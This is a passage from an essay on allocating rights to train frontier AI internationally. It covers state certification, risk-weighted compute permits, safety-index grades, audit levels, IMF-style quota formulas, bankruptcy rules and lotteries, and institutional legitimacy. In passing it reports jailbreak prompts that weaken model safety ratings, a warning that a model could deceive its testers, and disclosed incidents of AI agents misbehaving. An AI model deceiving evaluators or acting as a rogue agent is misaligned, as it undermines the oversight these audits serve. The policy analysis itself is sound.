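Under a scheme that certifies states instead of inspecting companies, domestic regulators would see a frontier developer's methods, while foreign inspectors would mostly examine the regulators. Trager and colleagues expect this to make the scheme more acceptable to the leading states, which worry about losing secrets. But a government could go easy on its own leading developer, and the IAIO might not notice. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a state could hold a certificate while its army built a frontier system that no outsider had examined. People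 in other countries would bear that risk too.

The auditors would find very different legal systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares how twenty governments regulate general-purpose AI. Nearly all cover the same four functions in similar terms, but they differ in almost everything else. Only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself to decide which models to regulate. A quarter of the legal instruments cover a single sector, such as finance, instead of AI in general. The study treats these as different kinds of regulation and does not rank them from weak to strong. An auditor who looked for particular wording would fail governments that had achieved the same result in another way, so the IAIO would do better to judge results, as FATF does.

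### Permits that cost more for riskier projects

Certification gives a yes or no answer, but a licensing body could also put a price on risk. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article that the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, starts from the European carbon market, where companies need a permit for each tonne they emit and can trade permits with one another. He proposes a cap on the compute used for high-stakes training runs and tradable permits to use it. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and their findings would determine a risk multiplier:

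*permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier*

For a hypothetical run that uses ten units of compute, a developer with good safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need eight permits, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need fifteen. If permits cost $100 million each, the first would pay $800 million and the second $1.5 billion. The careless developer would have a reason to spend up to $700 million to match its rival's safeguards. If the regulator issued 120 permits, they would cover fifteen such runs by careful developers or eight by careless ones.

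The permits ration something closer to risk than to compute, so this does not give the more competent a larger share in the sense that the argument about consent failed to support. Two countries with eight permits each may impose about the same risk on outsiders, even though the more careful one can use more compute. The multiplier does not determine how many permits each country should have initially.

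Christoph would auction permits, which favours whoever has the most money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) makes a similar point about a plan by Larsen and colleagues, in which states would sell permits to build compute and robots, then pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Everyone would receive the dividend, but a few owners would keep the machines. Part of the revenue from Christoph's auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

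The consent argument raises a more basic problem. A rich, careless developer could buy fifteen permits and go ahead, but its payment would not make the risk acceptable to the people who bore it. A licensing body would therefore need a minimum safety standard that payment could not replace, and would apply the multiplier only to developers who met it. Without any multiplier, a permit market would not reward safety. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), for example, proposes a market that rewards efficiency, because of AI's energy use and because academics and small companies cannot afford its computing costs.

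The multiplier would also adjust a quantity only loosely related to danger. Christoph himself says that compute is not harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that training compute predicts risk poorly, partly because it leaves out how widely people use a model, and concludes that it may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. Christoph also expects some developers to split their training runs to stay below the threshold.

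His comparison with banking is less reassuring than he intends. Regulators make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and the 2004 international rules let large banks estimate many of those risks with their own models. Regulators have since restricted this because banks had an interest in low estimates. In the invented example, the gap between 0.8 and 1.5 is worth $700 million for a single run, so AI companies would have the same interest in low estimates.

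### What developers have demonstrated so far

Every version of this rule requires someone who can tell a safe developer from a reckless one. The most recent independent ratings are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. One area, existential safety, covers companies' plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

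| Developer | Parent company's home | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

A pass mark of C would limit eligibility to three developers, all with American parent companies, while a pass mark of B would amount to a worldwide ban, since no developer would qualify. With a pass mark of C+, OpenAI's licence would depend on rounding, because the index gives its score of 2.28 as a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

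A company's country was also a poor guide to its grade. American companies came first and seventh. The French company Mistral came last, although the European Union is among the leaders in AI regulation, so outsiders would not have learned much about Mistral from a certificate for France.

These grades are much weaker evidence than a licensing body would need. The reviewers relied mainly on public information and could not check what companies told them. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's questionnaire, and they received the four lowest scores. A low grade may mean that a company is careless or only that it is secretive. A licensing body that put the burden of proof on applicants could refuse a company for secrecy alone, but it should not conclude that the company's models are more dangerous.

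Good grades are also hard to interpret. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. This may show that companies abandon commitments when they become expensive, but a licence holder under a cap might behave better because it would no longer face unlicensed rivals.

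Tests of the models themselves also have limits. Stanford HAI reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings on the AILuminate benchmark under normal use, but that all the models did worse when testers used prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Häggström adds that no finite set of tests can cover everything users will try, and that a model capable of deceiving its testers could make the results worthless.

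Incidents after release are another source of evidence. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). A licensing body could count such cases against a company or give it credit for publishing them. If it only counted them against the company, applicants would learn not to publish them.

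Inspectors with access to companies' internal records could learn more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. A licence would therefore have to depend on continued monitoring, with a new review after any major change.

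Examiners can already identify some plainly inadequate developers, but they cannot yet confirm that an impressive developer is hiding nothing. LaFollette would accept a less accurate test when the activity could do enormous harm and the restriction on the applicant is minor, which supports refusing licences on the basis of existing tests. He also says that if tests are faulty enough, governments should stop regulating the activity until better tests exist. For parenting, that would let anyone raise children. MIRI would draw the opposite conclusion about frontier AI, that nobody should build it until researchers know how to test it.

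### Competence and wealth

Safety work needs expensive staff, computing power and access to advanced models, so a competence test is likely to favour countries that already have them. Trager and colleagues think smaller or poorer states could not feasibly build and maintain the kind of regulator that the United States or China could. If they are right, a fair-sounding test could produce nearly the same allocation as grandfathering.

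A lack of money can make competence impossible to acquire, even though having money does not guarantee it, as xAI's grade shows. This is a serious objection to a test that gives applicants no help in qualifying. If a licensing body stops the Kenyan engineers for everyone's protection, the people it protects owe them a fair chance to qualify. This obligation resembles Rawls's duty of assistance, and it too has an end point, since it would be complete once Kenya could pass.

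In aviation, for example, after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. France, Britain and Singapore provided courses, and the country resolved the serious safety concern. Trager and colleagues would go further by letting the IAIO monitor companies directly for any state that asked, while the state kept the power to punish them. Governments that could not afford a technical agency could then still earn a certificate. Revenue from Christoph's permit scheme could help pay for this. If developers paid $50 billion a year for the whole cap, 2% would be $1 billion.

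Assistance of this kind can give a country a competent regulator but not a frontier developer. It also must not pass on dangerous knowledge. Trager and colleagues note that some safety standards would reveal how the most advanced systems work, so the states that know most may refuse to explain those standards. Kenya would then have to meet a requirement without knowing the reason for it.

### Who writes and marks the test

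Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few private companies have most of the expertise needed to write the standards, and two of the twelve people who wrote their proposal worked at Microsoft. This shows how hard it is to write standards without the industry, though it does not make the proposal wrong. A requirement for three years of experience with frontier safety testing might seem sensible to everyone writing the standards, but it would exclude every newcomer.

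The companies could advise without having the decisive vote. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. They also suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Reserved seats may persuade those states to join, but they would give more influence to governments whose companies would have to pass the test. It would help to make standard-setters explain how a competent newcomer could meet each requirement.

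Judges can also be partisan without a commercial interest. The Future of Life Institute both grades AI companies and campaigns for AI regulation. Its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* includes news of a multimillion-dollar national campaign that it launched in early 2026. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A careful company might reject that policy. The field is also small. Trager sat on the panel of seven, co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues, and is the lead author of the certification proposal.

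Governments would be more worrying judges of safety competence than campaigners would. The US government has already sorted countries by how much it trusts them when deciding who could buy chips, and American and Chinese officials would each have strong reasons to find fault with the other country's developers. Putting the burden of proof on applicants would make this worse, because a hostile examiner could reject an application just by saying he was unconvinced.

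To protect their independence, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. Another body, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, would check the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to companies paying their auditors. In an international regime, the licensing body could collect the fees and assign the auditors.

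Countries would also have to accept each other's auditors. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends extending to AI the networks through which accredited certifiers in different countries recognise one another's work. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has member bodies review each other and forbids countries to repeat each other's tests, partly so that nobody can use testing as a political weapon. The body issuing frontier licences could draw assessors from several regions, publish as much of their reasoning as security allowed, and let rejected applicants appeal to a different team.

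Using independent assessors would still not settle where the pass mark should be. They can estimate how likely a project is to go wrong, but their expertise gives them no authority to decide how much of that risk Kenyans, or anyone else, should have to accept.

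## Combining the principles in one formula

A safety test can determine which states qualify for a share of a permitted total, but not how large each share should be. If negotiators could not agree on another principle for dividing the total, they would probably write a formula that combined several. Governments have done this at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and there is one detailed proposal for doing it with AI. The effects of such formulas are easiest to see in an invented example with small numbers.

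### Five states and a hundred units

Suppose a treaty allows 100 units of compute a year for frontier training. A frontier run takes 25 units, so at most four runs can happen each year. Five states have joined, and two of them, A and B, loosely resemble the United States and China.

| State | Population (millions) | Share of present compute | Income per head | Safety certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
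| A | 300 | 75% | $80,000 | yes |
| B | 1,400 | 15% | $14,000 | yes |
| C | 1,450 | 2% | $3,000 | no |
| D | 450 | 8% | $40,000 | yes |
| E | 1,400 | 0% | $2,000 | no |

Dividing a state's population by its income per head gives a crude score for need, which rises with the number of people and with their poverty. The principles then produce these shares:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Who could train |
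|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per state | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | nobody |
| Population | 6 | 28 | 29 | 9 | 28 | B, C, E |
| Existing capability | 75 | 15 | 2 | 8 | 0 | A (three runs) |
| Need | 0.3 | 7.7 | 37.2 | 0.9 | 53.9 | C, E (two runs) |
| Equal among the certified | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 | A, B, D |

Every state could train a frontier model under at least one of these rules, but none could under all of them. Equal shares for all five would again amount to a ban. Each of the other rules would allow three runs and leave exactly 25 units unused, enough for a fourth run if their holders could combine them.

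If states also had to pass the safety test before using their shares, only B could train under the population rule. Under the need rule no state could, since C and E would hold 91 of the 100 units and neither has a certificate.

### Taking an average

The obvious way to combine principles is a weighted average:

*share = w₁ × equal share + w₂ × population share + w₃ × capability share + w₄ × need share*

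The weights add up to one. If each is a quarter, A gets 25.3 units, B 17.7, C 22.1, D 9.5 and E 25.5, so A and E could each train one model. This is odd because E has no chips and no certificate, while B has both and is about seven units short. If negotiators raised the weight on capability to 40% and cut the other three to 20% each, E would drop to 20.4 units and only A could train a model.

A fairly small change in the weights changes who builds frontier AI, and the arguments for the separate principles do not determine the weights. Someone can be convinced that people have equal claims, and that early developers may keep part of what they built, without knowing whether population should count for 25% or 35%. Diplomats would have to bargain over the percentages, knowing how each one would affect their own countries.

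Averaging is easier to defend for money. Someone unsure whether need or population matters more might sensibly split a fund between the two, and every country would receive part of what it was owed on either view. But B's 17.7 units would not be enough to produce a frontier model.

Safety competence fits especially badly into an average, because a state could make up for failing the test by being poor or populous. If negotiators added an equal split among certified states as a fifth term and weighted all five at 20%, C would still get 17.6 units and E 20.4, though neither is certified. If they instead applied the test first and divided the units only among the certified states, A, B and D, the choice of principle would matter just as much. Dividing by population would give B 65 units, enough for two runs, and neither A nor D could train. Dividing by existing compute would give A 77 units,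 enough for three runs.

### The IMF's quota formula

The IMF, which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, assigns each member a quota. As the IMF (2026) explains in its *Diriyah Guiding Principles*, a member's quota determines how much it must contribute and what share it receives when the fund issues special drawing rights, a reserve asset. The quota also guides how much the member can borrow. A member's voting power depends on its quota and a small number of "basic votes", which are equal for all members.

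The current formula dates from 2008. With each variable measured as the country's share of the world total, it is:

*calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95*

The four weights are the IMF's. Openness is the volume of a country's payments to and from the rest of the world, and variability is how much its foreign income and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent shrinks large shares a little, and the IMF then rescales all the shares to total 100%. If the licensing body did the same to the compute shares in the example, A's allocation would fall from 75 units to 73.1 and C's would rise from 2 to 2.3.

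Several of the principles for AI have a counterpart here. GDP and reserves measure capability, and basic votes treat states as equals, but population is not included. Variability is a proxy for need, because a country with unstable foreign income is more likely to have to borrow. It is a poor proxy, because a large economy has large fluctuations in dollar terms even if it copes with them easily.

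According to *A Challenging Imperative*, a Boston University report by Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), the formula only guides negotiations over quotas, and governments usually apply it to newly created quotas without redistributing the old ones. If they applied it strictly to all quotas, the American share of the votes would fall from 16.5% to 13.99%, and China's would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%. Changes to quotas need 85% of the votes, so the United States can now block them alone. It would lose that power under a strict application, which could not pass without its vote.

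A formula based mostly on economic size would also cut the share of the poor countries of sub-Saharan Africa, because their economies have grown more slowly than China's. Yet these countries are among the most likely to need a loan, so governments have promised to protect the poorest members' shares regardless of the formula's result.

From the start, people have judged the IMF's quota formulas by their results. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who devised the first one in the 1940s, later recalled that his superior, Harry Dexter White, had told him roughly what quotas the main Allies should get. One of the four principles behind the 2008 formula is that it should "produce results that are broadly acceptable to the membership". Colodenco and colleagues similarly limit their search for a better formula to versions under which the United States and the euro area keep their vetoes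 and China does not gain one. Within those limits, they recommend raising the weight of GDP to 85% and relying more on a measure that adjusts for local prices, which would increase developing countries' combined share.

Members now disagree about whether the 2008 formula meets its own principles, and they have agreed to work on a new one. In April 2026 the IMF's ministerial committee endorsed the guiding principles, which say that no single review should change any member's share excessively. The United States had still not ratified the previous review (Bretton Woods Project, 2026), although that review raised all quotas by 50% without changing members' shares.

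Much of the difficulty comes from using one number for several purposes. A country's need to borrow gives it a claim to loans, but not to contribute more or outvote others. Colodenco and colleagues suggest that governments consider separating votes from access to the fund's money. An AI regime that used one share for compute, votes and income would have the same problem. In the example, E has the strongest claim to income but the weakest case for a training quota.

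### "Intelsat for AGI"

The closest thing to such a formula for AI is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill proposes a single project, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval.

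The United States would get 52% of the equity. The other founders would share 15%: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with Washington, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Other governments and companies could buy 23% in stages. The remaining 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not attacked members or trained models above the limit without permission. Half of this would be split equally among those countries and half in proportion to population.

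Most of the formula therefore rewards capability, alliances and money. MacAskill says that the American majority is meant to make the plan feasible, and that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's people. Equal shares and population shares apply to only a tenth of the total, which recipients would not have to pay for. If the project made a profit of $100 billion and all 193 UN members were in good standing, Kenya would receive about $61 million, or $1 per person. India would receive about $880 million, or 63 cents per person, and Tuvalu about $26 million, or $2,600 per person.

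The plan can be applied to the five-state example with A in the American role, D in the other founders' role, and B buying the whole 23%. A would then hold about 53% of the equity, B 25%, D 16%, and C and E together less than 5%, although they have 57% of the people. A division by existing compute would give C and E even less.

Because the shares are equity, a holder with 2% gets 2% of the profits, and no state is left with a useless fraction of a training run. Shares held by countries also carry votes, but no share gives its holder a right to build frontier AI. The United States could make most decisions alone, but major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

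The founders together would have 67%, just enough to reach the threshold without anyone else. Companies could buy equity but could not vote, which creates a problem that MacAskill does not discuss. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on offer, the United States would hold exactly two-thirds of the voting equity, and only the requirement for the founders' separate consent would restrain it. The draft treaty at the end of the document omits that requirement. MacAskill calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. This one would be easy to correct.

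### When accepted claims exceed the total

The IMF and MacAskill calculate shares from facts about countries. A licensing body might instead face states whose claims it had already accepted but could not meet in full. Economists call this a claims problem, and the standard example is a bankrupt firm that owes more than it has. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson 2014) traces the formal study of such problems to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler followed in 1985 with a mathematical account of rulings in the Talmud, the ancient collection of Jewish law.

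Suppose the five states have submitted training plans, and the body accepts claims of 90, 60, 20, 25 and 5 units. These add up to 200, twice the cap. Three simple rules would divide the 100 units as follows:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Who could train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 45 | 30 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 | A, B |
| Equal awards | 25 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 5 | A, B, D |
| Equal losses | 65 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (two runs), B |

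The proportional rule gives every state the same fraction of its claim, here a half. Under equal awards, every state's share rises at the same rate until it reaches that state's claim, so E stops at 5, C stops at 20, and the other three share what is left. Under equal losses, every state gives up the same amount, but none can lose more than it claimed. A and B each give up 25 units, and C, D and E, which claimed no more than that, get nothing.

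Aumann and Maschler's rule switches between the last two methods. When the cap is less than half the sum of the claims, it uses equal awards, with each award limited to half of the state's claim. Above that point it uses equal losses. With a cap of 50 units, A, B and D would get 12.5 each, C would get 10 and E 2.5. At 100 units the result is the same as under the proportional rule, because the amount awarded equals the shortfall, and a rule that treats gains and losses alike must then give each state half its claim.

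Heilmann and Wintein (2015), in *How to be fairer*, question the assumption, common among philosophers, that fairness means proportionality. They argue that this does not follow from the principle that everyone's claim deserves equal treatment, because equal awards and equal losses also treat equal claims equally. Which rule is fair depends on what the claims are. If they are what people need to survive, equal awards may be better, since they bring more people up to the minimum. If they are investments in risky financial products, equal losses may be better. By this reasoning, claims to compute for hospitals and schools should get equal awards, while claims based on companies' bets on future growth should at most get equal losses.

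Experiments support the view that context matters. Thomson describes one in which people preferred roughly proportional division when a bankrupt firm had to repay its investors, but a more equal division when a state could not pay promised pensions. In another, people who considered the rules in the abstract tended to favour proportional division, while pairs who bargained over real money ended up closer to equal awards.

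The rules also differ in how easily states could manipulate them. If A claimed 180 units instead of 90, the proportional rule would raise its share from 45 to 62, but equal awards would still give it 25. The licensing body could reduce the benefit of inflated claims by treating any claim above 100 as a claim to 100. Under equal awards, however, A could raise its total from 25 to 38 by splitting into two halves that each claimed 45 and got 19. Equal losses would encourage mergers, since C and D would get nothing separately but 13 units if they claimed together. Only the proportional rule gives claimants the same total whether or not they split or merge, which is a good practical argument for it where states or companies can reorganise.

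None of these rules can establish where a claim comes from. Heilmann and Wintein discuss John Broome's view that a person's claim to a good is a reason, owed to her, why she should have it. The claim may come from need, desert or an agreement. A ministry's application for 90 units is not a claim in this sense until somebody shows why the others owe it the units. The principles in the earlier sections would have to show this first, and a claims rule could then only divide the shortage among the claimants.

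### Selling the units

If states can sell their units, the starting shares mainly determine who pays whom. Suppose units sell for $500 million each, which makes the whole cap worth $50 billion. Suppose also that at this price A's developers want enough for three runs, B's want enough for one, and nobody else wants to train. Trading would then leave A with 75 units and B with 25 under any of the five rules. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, a right ends up with whoever values it most, regardless of who held it first.

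The rules would still have very different financial effects. A would pay nothing for its units if the body allocated them by existing capability, $27.5 billion under equal shares, $34.5 billion under population shares and $37.4 billion under need. E would get nothing under the capability rule, $14 billion under the population rule and $27 billion under the need rule. The $27 billion is about $19 a person, or nearly 1% of E's average income. Trading also solves the problem of leftover units, because four runs can go ahead even if every state starts with 20 units.

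The conclusion depends on a working market. If A were the one very large buyer, it could hold the price down, or it could buy the whole cap to stop B from training. Governments might refuse to sell to a rival at any price. A treaty could limit how much one state may hold. E would also be no closer to building AI itself, as with Tonga and its satellite slots.

Much also depends on whether states or companies receive the units. In the market for efficient AI that Bornstein and Bedi propose, companies would get free allowances for running models, but training would have no cap. Free allowances are meant to keep companies from moving to countries without the rule. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares because a company with hundreds of millions of users, such as OpenAI, would have to cut back while a small one had plenty to spare. They use a formula common in carbon markets:

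*allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor*

Output is the number of operations the company performs. The benchmark is how much power an efficient company would need for each operation. Regulators can use the assistance factor to favour or penalise particular companies. Suppose two companies perform the same number of operations and each receives 100 allowances. If one needs 80 and the other 120, the more efficient company can sell its 20 spare allowances to the other.

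This formula has two serious drawbacks for an international cap. First, allowances grow with output, so the body would have to scale them all down to keep within a fixed total. Second, a country without AI companies would receive no allowances to sell. A population rule would pay that country's people, whereas Bornstein and Bedi's rule sends the money to companies that already run AI efficiently. The permit plan by Larsen and colleagues avoids free allocation by auctioning permits, but it leaves governments to divide the revenue.

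### Drawing lots

If a treaty forbade sales for security reasons, a fair division could leave no state able to train a frontier model. Suppose the cap is 50 units, enough for two training runs, and A, B and D have equal claims. Equal division would give each state 16.7 units, too few for a run. If the body instead drew lots for two licences of 25 units, each state would have a two-in-three chance of getting one. Each state's expected share would still be 16.7 units, so the lottery would treat the three as equally as the division does, and two of them could train.

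Broome argued in 1990 that a lottery can be fair when people have equal claims to a good that cannot go to all of them. An equal chance satisfies part of each person's claim, even if she loses. But a chance is a poor substitute for the good itself, so a lottery makes sense only if sharing would destroy most of the value. If A, B and D were willing to pool their quotas in two joint projects, they would have no reason to draw lots.

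Lotteries can also reflect unequal claims. Suppose all five states had passed the safety test and the body returned to the claims of 90, 60, 20, 25 and 5, with 100 units to distribute. The proportional awards, counted in runs of 25 units, are 1.8 for A, 1.2 for B, 0.4 for C, 0.5 for D and 0.1 for E. A and B would each get one licence outright. That would leave two licences and fractions of 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.4 for C, 0.5 for D and 0.1 for E, which add up to two. The body could lay these fractions end to end along a line, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and give one licence to the state at that point and the other to the state at the point 1 further along. If it drew 0.55, A and D would win. Every state would get its proportional share on average, including E, which would win one time in ten.

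A winning C would receive 25 units after claiming only 20. The body would have to accept this, since 20 units would be useless for a frontier run. Thomson reports a 2002 proof by Hervé Moulin that, when units are indivisible, a proportional lottery is the only kind that treats equal claims alike and gives consistent chances when the total is later raised or lowered. *Compensation and sacrifice in the probabilistic rationing of indivisible units* (Martínez and Moreno-Ternero, 2021) identifies the principles that support the lottery versions of equal awards and equal losses.

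A lottery is harder to defend if the first winners could gain a permanent lead. Repeating the draw every year and giving losers priority the next time would even out the number of licences, but it would not help a state whose rivals had used the first year to become much more powerful. The states would then have to agree, before the first draw, either to limit what the winners could do with their models or to share the results.

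Lotteries also work badly when winners can sell what they win. In the 1980s the US Federal Communications Commission allocated mobile-phone licences by lottery and received nearly 400,000 applications. The economist John McMillan described how a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and promptly sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. The lottery determined only who received the money. If frontier licences could be resold, the licensing body could instead sell them itself and divide the proceeds among all the claimants.

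## What makes the allocating body legitimate

A lottery, formula or auction settles who may build frontier AI only if the losers accept that the licensing body had a right to use that method. Whatever rule negotiators chose, some governments would think it unfair, and an institution would have to apply it to them anyway.

### The right to decide

Philosophers use "legitimacy" in two senses. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to make rules and to try to get people to follow them. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if the people it governs believe that it has this right. An institution can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Judges may decide cases properly in a country where most people think they take bribes, and a dictator may use propaganda to win the trust of people he has no right to rule. A licensing body would need both kinds.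 It would have no police of its own, so it would depend on governments that believed in its authority. If that belief were mistaken, those governments would be enforcing orders that nobody had a duty to obey.

Neither sense of legitimacy is the same as justice. Ghana might want quotas to follow population, while Iceland might want equal shares per state. If the body adopted a mixture, both governments could think the result wrong and still accept it, as a party accepts losing an election. A fair result can also come from an institution with no right to impose it. Even if the limits on chip exports that the United States announced in January 2025 had been fair, the Swiss government could still have asked who had authorised the United States to set a limit for Switzerland.

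The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed an influential standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They do not require a legitimate institution to be just, because people disagree about what global justice demands and need working institutions to make any progress towards it. Their standard has roughly five parts:

1. Democratic states consent to the institution and continue to do so.
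2. It meets a minimum of moral acceptability, which means that it does not persistently violate the least controversial human rights.
3. It offers a comparative benefit. An institution loses its claim to support if it goes on performing worse than an alternative that states could feasibly adopt.
4. It has institutional integrity, so that there is no pattern of gross mismatch between its conduct and its own stated goals and procedures.
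5. Outsiders can hold it to account. They can get the information they need to judge it, and they can challenge the terms on which it answers to them.

Buchanan and Keohane rely on the consent of democratic states rather than of all states, because many governments don't represent their people and a weak state's signature may show only that it had no better choice. Any cap on AI needs China's consent to work, but China is not a democracy, so under this standard its signature would not make the cap more legitimate. A two-member council, as in MIRI's draft, would rest on the consent of a single democracy. India, Brazil and Japan own little compute, but by the same standard their agreement would matter a great deal.

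In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, say they think that people who write about governing AI focus too much on whether it leads to good outcomes and neglect how decisions are made. They start from the view that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, under which, roughly, the people subject to binding rules have a chance to take part in making them. They conclude that much of today's global AI governance lacks properties that legitimacy requires.

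If a body prevented a catastrophe while giving most of the world no say, Buchanan and Keohane would count the benefit heavily in its favour, but Erman and Furendal would still call it illegitimate. One way to reduce the disagreement is to separate a ban on frontier training from the exceptions to it. If frontier training could kill everyone, the Kenyan engineers would have a good reason to obey a ban whoever issued it, because the danger alone would justify stopping. But the danger would not give them a reason to accept the body's decision to license a company in California and refuse a team in Nairobi that had passed the same tests. For that, they would need a reason to defer to the body's judgement, so legitimacy matters even more for allocating rights than for capping them.

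### How the five principles fare

Most democracies are small, so most would readily consent to equal shares per state. Equal shares are harder to defend on comparative benefit, because a body that handed out 193 quotas, each too small for a frontier training run, would do worse than one that arranged for states to pool them. If states rented out their quotas instead, the body's integrity would be in doubt, because its register would list equal holdings while a few renters ran the industry.

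Allocating shares by population would divide the democracies, since India would gain and the United States would lose. It would also make the human rights condition harder to meet. If the Saudi government used its people's quota to train surveillance models, a licensing body that knew this would be helping to violate their rights. The body could attach conditions to the quota to prevent this, but that would make it harder to claim its members' consent, since many would never have agreed to let it judge how they treat their citizens.

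Allocating shares by existing capability would weaken accountability if votes followed the shares. The states with the most projects to inspect would also have the most power over the inspectors, and they could block reform, as the United States can at the IMF. Consent would be weak among democracies without frontier developers. Integrity would also be at risk if the leading states made promises in return for their position, because they might not keep them. The nuclear powers promised in 1968 to negotiate disarmament and still have their arsenals.

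Allocation by need is hard to fault morally, but a body that gave the Democratic Republic of Congo a training quota when its people needed clinics would do worse on the comparative benefit condition. Sharing income by need avoids this problem, but the body's integrity then depends on whether the money arrives, and COVAX fell far short of its own targets.

A test of safety competence fits the standard well in most respects, since outsiders have an obvious interest in the body refusing reckless developers. It is again weak on accountability, but for a different reason. Some of the evidence would reveal how to build dangerous systems, so the examiners could not publish all of it, and a rejected applicant might be unable to tell an honest refusal from a political one. Giving independent assessors access to the unpublished evidence would satisfy only people who trusted the assessors, so accountability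 would depend largely on how the body chose them.

### "Plan A" as a hard case

The plan by Larsen and colleagues to sell permits for compute and robots and pay citizens a dividend comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario that a group of American forecasters published in July. They present it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and to delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. If the deal breaks down, each country can destroy the other's compute but would lose its own.

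The AI 2040 scenario is a hard case because it is open in ways that most proposals are not, and because it is partly intended to prevent a few people from gaining too much power. It also includes a cap with divisible rights. The member countries, called the Consortium, let their stock of compute and robots grow at most fourfold a year. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the American limits for 2032, 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a price of about $200,000 for a permit to build one robot. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction these permits and use the proceeds to fund the dividend.

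In a passage that the trading site Webull quotes, the US government pays most of its permit fees "to all American adults". The payment starts at $45,000 a person in 2032. With about 270 million American adults, the total would be around $12 trillion that year. Divided among everyone in the world, the same money would come to about $1,500 each, more than the average annual income in the poorest countries.

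How much people outside the United States received would depend largely on their own country's cap. The reviewer who quotes the American limits reports no rule for setting them, and thinks dividing the caps between the United States and China would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Per-person limits would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on what each country had when it signed.

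Allocating compute by existing stocks would favour the United States, and allocating it by population would favour China. The reverse is true for robots, so each government would be tempted to defend one principle for compute and the other for robots. If the Consortium had to apply the same principle to both, each side would gain on one good and lose on the other, and each would have to give reasons it was willing to hear from its rival. The Consortium would still have to choose between the two principles, but the choice would seem to depend less on which side was stronger.

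### Bargaining clout

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the most direct objection to the AI Futures Project's scenario, that it contains only half a deal. The project explains in detail how the United States and China would monitor compute and threaten to destroy it, but says almost nothing about how they would decide what to allow.

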